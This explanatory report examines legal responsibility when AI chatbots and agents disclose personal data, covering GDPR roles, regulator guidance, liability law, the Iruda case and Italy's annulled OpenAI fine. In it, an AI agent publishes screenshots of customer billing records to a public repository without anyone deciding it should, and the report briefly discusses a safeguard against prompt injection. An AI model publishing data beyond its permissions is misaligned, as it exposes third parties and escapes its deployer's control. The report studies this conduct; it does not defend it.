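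People also want a responsible party to do more than take the blame. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguish blame from the duties to explain a decision to those it affects and to prevent future harm. Chatbots gave out the phone number of Fernando, the engineer in Spain, as that of various businesses. It was clear that Google ran the chatbot that did this most often, but Fernando had no explanation of where the number came from.

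### Who is the controller?

The law can give someone a duty without settling whether they deserve moral blame. Under the GDPR, the main duties fall on the controller, who decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and has narrower duties, which include following the controller's instructions and keeping the data secure.

*Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (2026) examines how the roles of controller and processor apply to AI suppliers. The June report by Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, covers its work with Eggsplain, a company that sells AI hardware and applications. The roles depend on who actually makes the decisions, whatever the contract calls the parties. A controller makes the decisions closely tied to the purpose of the processing, such as which kinds of data to use, whose data to use,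 and how long to keep it. A processor may decide practical matters such as software and working methods. The same company can be a controller for one operation and a processor for another.

IMY worked through four situations:

| What the supplier does | Supplier's usual role | Customer's usual role |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on another company's application unchanged | None in the customer's use of it | Controller for its own use |
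| Fine-tunes a model on its own initiative to sell to many customers | Controller for the fine-tuning | Controller for its own later use |
| Fine-tunes a model on one customer's instructions | Processor | Controller |
| Decides together with the customer why and how to fine-tune a model | Joint controller | Joint controller |

After delivery, the customer is normally the controller for whatever it does with the application, and a supplier that hosts it is usually a processor. IMY adds that a shared commercial interest does not make two companies joint controllers unless they also decide together why and how to process the data.

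The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) puts more of the responsibility on developers. Its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* notes that "developer" and "deployer" do not correspond neatly to "controller" and "processor". A developer that chooses the training data is the controller for that choice. If it then offers the model as a closed service, its customers often can't inspect the data or change the model's basic behaviour, so the developer's training decisions partly determine what happens in use. The ICO therefore considers joint control more likely than a controller–processor arrangement in many such cases. It warns that the customer may otherwise be the sole controller for risks it can neither identify nor manage.

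Suppose a clinic offers patients a chatbot built on a closed model, and the chatbot gives out a stranger's phone number that the model memorised in training. On the Swedish approach, the clinic is the natural controller for the answer, and the developer is its processor if the developer hosts the model. The ICO's approach fits this disclosure better, because the clinic did not choose to include the number and had no way of finding it. If the chatbot instead reveals another patient's appointment from the clinic's files, the case for treating the clinic as the controller is much stronger, because it chose the data and gave the model access to them.

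The ICO's paper is a consultation on its "emerging thinking", so it isn't binding. It also covers openly published models, and people who adapt one on their own computers are probably separate controllers.

### An agent is not a party

An agent seems to complicate this division because it makes choices of its own. Under European data protection guidance, deciding who receives personal data is generally part of the controller's role. When an agent put screenshots in a public repository, it chose to make them available to anyone, which neither the employer nor the employee had decided to do.

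The AEPD considers agents a "means" of processing, like other computer systems. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, summarises this to mean that an agent is a technical means and not an autonomous legal actor. An agent therefore can't become a controller, and the organisation that deploys it for its own purposes remains responsible. In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority also warned that organisations remain fully accountable for the agents they deploy.

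The AEPD recommends asking, for each outside service an agent uses, what role the provider would have if a person had done the agent's work. A provider that supplies opening hours and can't link the request to anyone has no role. One that stores or translates personal data for the deployer is a processor. If a hospital's agent sends treatment costs to an insurer, the hospital and the insurer are both controllers, as they would be if a clerk had sent the costs.

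Under this approach, a company whose agent pastes an entire email into a translation tool has engaged a processor, perhaps without knowing it. As the controller, the company is supposed to map such data flows in advance, check the terms of each service and restrict which services the agent can reach. This is hard when an agent can find new tools by itself, as the agents that found gitshot did, so deployers have good reason to allow only tools on an approved list.

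The guidance also includes a "rule of 2", which the AEPD describes as a minimum safeguard. In the version for agents, an unsupervised agent should do at most two of three things: handle untrusted content, access sensitive information, and act on the outside world. The rule mainly guards against prompt injection. An agent that reads only its own company's code and publishes a screenshot containing a customer's bill does only two of these, so it would satisfy the rule despite the disclosure.

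The AEPD warns against shifting all the blame to whoever was supposed to supervise the agent. Users and supervisors can have clearly assigned responsibilities, but the controller must still choose and design the system carefully. This warning is sensible because relying on tired staff to catch every leak is a weak precaution. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, many people preferred an agent's draft without noticing what it disclosed.

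### Security and notification

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, given the available technology and its cost. It does not require them to prevent every disclosure. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, the accidental or unlawful disclosure of personal data. Because this definition includes accidental disclosure, a company can't avoid its duties by showing that nobody intended it.

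A controller has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to people is high, the controller must also tell them directly. A processor has to inform the controller of a breach without undue delay.

These rules fit the published screenshots well, because billing records that should have stayed inside a company became available to anyone. If the manufacturer was handling the records for the utility company, it would have had to alert the utility, which would have had to assess the risk to its customers and notify the regulator if necessary. The 72 hours would have started when the company learned of the pictures, for example from Glow, and not when the agent uploaded them without anyone at the company knowing.

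A chatbot giving out a phone number is less clearly a breach. If the chatbot found the number on a public web page, nobody's security failed, though the company may have broken other rules by repeating it. If the model reproduced the number from its weights, a regulator could treat the lack of safeguards against extraction as a security failure. If the model invented the number, there was no confidential record to secure. A person who keeps getting calls as a result may therefore never receive a breach notice, even if the company knows about the problem.

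### Compensation under Article 82

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial or other harm if they can show an infringement, damage, and a causal link between them. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. Either escapes liability if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. If several organisations are responsible for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them, which can then recover a share from the others.

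In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that people seeking compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR must show that an infringement harmed them, but that the harm need not reach any threshold of seriousness. Later that year, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, it held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as harm, and that the controller must prove its security was adequate.

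In a 2024 case, an employee of a German electronics shop mistakenly gave one customer's papers, including bank details, to another customer, and the shop recovered them about half an hour later. The court held that the mistake did not by itself prove that the shop's security was inadequate. It also held that a purely hypothetical fear does not justify compensation if the other customer demonstrably never learned what the papers contained. By analogy, a company could defend itself by showing that nobody opened its agent's public repository. That defence would be hard to use in the PixelLeak incident, since Glow's researchers evidently opened some of the images.

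In another 2024 case, a company argued that one of its employees had ignored its instructions. The court held that this was not enough to avoid liability, because the company had to ensure that its staff followed its instructions. It would be surprising if a company could avoid liability by blaming an AI agent that it had selected and configured.

It is harder to say when an agent's developer would be liable as a processor. One could argue that the developer's system departed from the employer's instructions, because nobody told the agent to publish the screenshots. But the agent ran on the employer's equipment with an employee's permissions, so it looks more like a tool the employer misused than a contractor who disobeyed. The Spanish guidance points towards the second view, but it does not address this question.

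### California and the EU's product liability law

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants in cases about harm allegedly caused by an AI system may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system.

The statute does not make them automatically liable. They can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether someone else was at fault. The statute also does not create a new right to sue over a disclosure, so a victim still needs an existing ground such as negligence. It removes the simplest version of Matthias's gap in court, but the parties can still argue about foreseeability, which would probably decide most of these cases.

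The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It explicitly counts software as a product, and courts judging whether a product is defective should consider its ability to keep learning. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

However, the directive does not cover disclosure itself. It compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Its preamble distinguishes corrupted data from leaked data and states that a privacy infringement does not trigger liability on its own. If a chatbot gave a violent man his former partner's new address and he injured her, she might have a claim, but she would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Fernando would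 have no claim for his unwanted calls unless they made him ill. Companies can't claim under the directive, so it would not help a business whose agent published its product plans.

### The Iruda case

In a rare judgment, a South Korean court ruled on a chatbot that exposed people's private messages. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, released the chatbot, Iruda, in December 2020. The company had obtained the messages through its other apps, including Science of Love, where users submitted chats from KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging service, to have their relationships analyzed.

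Scatter Lab collected about 10 billion lines of conversation and selected 100 million of them for Iruda's database, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. Iruda chose its replies from this database, so it could repeat a sentence that a real person had written to a partner. Phone numbers and addresses appeared in its conversations with users, and the model did not need to have memorised them to reproduce them.

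The Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's regulator, found that Scatter Lab had used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them. The company had told users that it might use their data for "new service development", but the regulator decided that nobody could have understood this to mean that their private chats would be used to build and run a chatbot. Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports that Scatter Lab had also collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent. It had posted AI models on GitHub along with 22 first names and 34 pieces of location information.

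The regulator announced penalties of 103.3 million won, or about $92,900, according to a Yonhap report reposted by PogoWasRight. More than half was a surcharge for the violations, and the rest was an administrative fine.

Users also sued. On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court found that Scatter Lab had used the data of around 600,000 people without clear, meaningful consent. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently disguised people's identities and that training the chatbot was scientific research. The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won (about $73 to $290), and Scatter Lab appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

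The awards were small but could add up to far more than the regulator's penalty, which came to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 people. If all of them had won the minimum award, Scatter Lab would have owed 60 billion won, about 580 times the penalty. In practice, only people who join a lawsuit receive an award.

The regulator and the court both based their main findings on an earlier, deliberate decision to use private messages without proper consent. Those findings did not depend on whether anyone had meant Iruda to reveal an address. The case is therefore good evidence that an unintended disclosure need not leave a responsibility gap, but it is weaker evidence for cases where the developer obtained the data lawfully and took reasonable care.

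### Italy's annulled fine

The best-known European case began in March 2023, when a bug unrelated to learned behaviour showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. After an investigation, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), in which it accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of the breach. It also alleged that OpenAI had not established a legal basis for training its models, had given people too little information, had no system to check users' ages, and had not run a public information campaign that the authority had ordered. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign.

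On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision imposing that fine because the Garante had lost the power to make it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop system, a company established in one EU country normally deals with that country's regulator about cross-border matters. OpenAI had no recognised EU establishment when ChatGPT launched or when the Garante formally began proceedings in January 2024. But Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as one on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the Garante issued the fine.

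The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that were already complete by then, and it had sent Ireland the files on the continuing ones. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board that a pending case should move to the new lead authority if there is no final decision yet. It added that the Garante's distinction would force judges to examine the nature of each infringement before determining which regulator was competent.

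The European Law Blog article *Establish, Then Escape?* calls this reasoning unpersuasive and argues that it creates an enforcement gap just after a product's launch. A company could release a chatbot, then have the case transferred by establishing itself in another country while a regulator was still investigating. But the new authority could still punish the earlier conduct, so the gap depends on how actively that authority pursues the case.

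The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) predicts that Ireland's regulator will take up the allegations. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* lists no further step after the annulment, although that does not rule out an appeal. The fine does not show that European regulators hold developers liable for what their models reveal, because the case started with an ordinary software bug and the court annulled the fine.

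### Four tests

Because there is so little case law on learned behaviour, it helps to ask the same questions about each party. These questions draw on ideas that recur in the law and in the moral arguments, but they are not a legal test. The table applies them to a company that both develops and runs a chatbot, as Google does with Gemini, and to an employee's agent that publishes screenshots.

| Question | Chatbot gives out a private number | Agent publishes screenshots |
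|---|---|---|
| Who chose the purpose? | The company decided that the chatbot should answer requests for phone numbers; the user wanted to reach a business | The employer chose to use agents, and the employee wanted pictures for a private review; neither chose publication |
| Who could foresee the disclosure? | The company, at first only as a general risk, then specifically once someone complained | The developer and employer as a general risk; gitshot's author in some detail |
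| Who could prevent it? | The company, by checking numbers or blocking one after a complaint | The employer, by restricting permissions; the developer, by making the agent ask before publishing; the employee, by checking where the images were |
| Who benefits from the system? | The company and its users | The employer and the developer |

In the chatbot case, the company is responsible under nearly every answer to this question. Its best defence is that it can't verify the owner of every phone number, and that refusing to give any number would make the chatbot useless to people looking for a pharmacy. This defence is reasonable for a first mistake but much weaker after a complaint, because the company then knows which number is wrong and can easily block it.

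If another business had built the chatbot on a developer's model, that business could argue that it had no way to inspect the training data or correct the model. This argument is strong if the number came from the model's weights, but weak if the business connected the model to a poor directory or ignored complaints, because those were its own choices.

The user has an even stronger defence. A woman who asks for a pharmacy's number has no reason to suspect that the number she receives belongs to an engineer. A user who repeatedly pressed a chatbot for a private person's number in order to harass them would have a weaker defence, because that user would intend the harm. The GDPR's household exemption also covers ordinary private use, so a private user is normally not a controller.

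Responsibility for the screenshots is more divided. The employer, the employee, the agent's developer, GitHub and the author of gitshot all helped make the leak possible, and removing any one contribution might have prevented it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Unlike Matthias's gap, it arises because too many parties could be blamed, and each can plausibly blame another.

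The developer can argue that it supplied a general tool, and that the employer chose what the agent could access and where it could publish. The developer could not know which screens in a customer's business were confidential. But it did train the agent's habits, and an agent that asks before making anything public would not need to recognise a confidential billing screen. Since Glow's report in September 2026, developers have also had specific notice of this kind of leak, so a similar incident next year would be harder to excuse.

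The employer should answer to its customers first, because it controlled the customer records and the agent's permissions, and the customers had no relationship with the agent's developer. The employer can argue that its scanners could not detect the unusual route the agent used, and that it had no power to retrain the model. That may show it was not especially careless before September, but it should still answer first. It can then seek a contribution from the developer. IMY points out that contract law, as well as the GDPR, governs whether a supplier must compensate its customer for a service that did not work as promised.

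The employee has the best defence if they asked only for screenshots in a private review and saw exactly that. The defence fails if they installed gitshot themselves after reading its privacy warning.

Who benefits from a system matters least when deciding who was at fault, because people can profit from a system they run with great care. It matters more when nobody was clearly at fault. Someone who never used the chatbot gained nothing from it, so it seems fairer for the company that profits to bear the loss from a rare error than for that person to.

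### What an affected person can do

Someone in Fernando's position should first collect evidence, because a chatbot may give a different answer the next day. A screenshot showing the date, the question and the product name is far more useful than only reporting that strangers keep calling. The person can then use the GDPR to ask what data the company holds about them and to have it corrected or erased. Erasure may not help with an invented number, so they may also want to ask the company to stop the system from giving out the number.

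A company normally has one month to respond. If its answer is inadequate, the person can complain to their national data protection authority without paying a fee or proving financial loss. Under the one-stop-shop system, another country's regulator may handle the complaint. The person can separately claim compensation in court, which makes most sense when the disclosure caused provable harm, such as the cost of moving house to escape a stalker, or when many people can sue together.

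Erasing data can make a later claim harder to prove. Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab announced it would discard Iruda's database and conversation model once the official investigations were complete. Users who wanted compensation asked for the database to be preserved, because they feared they could not otherwise show that it included their messages. A person who wants both privacy and compensation may therefore need the company to stop using the data immediately but keep a secure copy until the case is over.

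The customers in the published screenshots probably don't know that anything happened, because they never used the agent and had no access to the code review. They have no reason to complain unless the company that held their records tells them, or someone finds the images and traces the customers.
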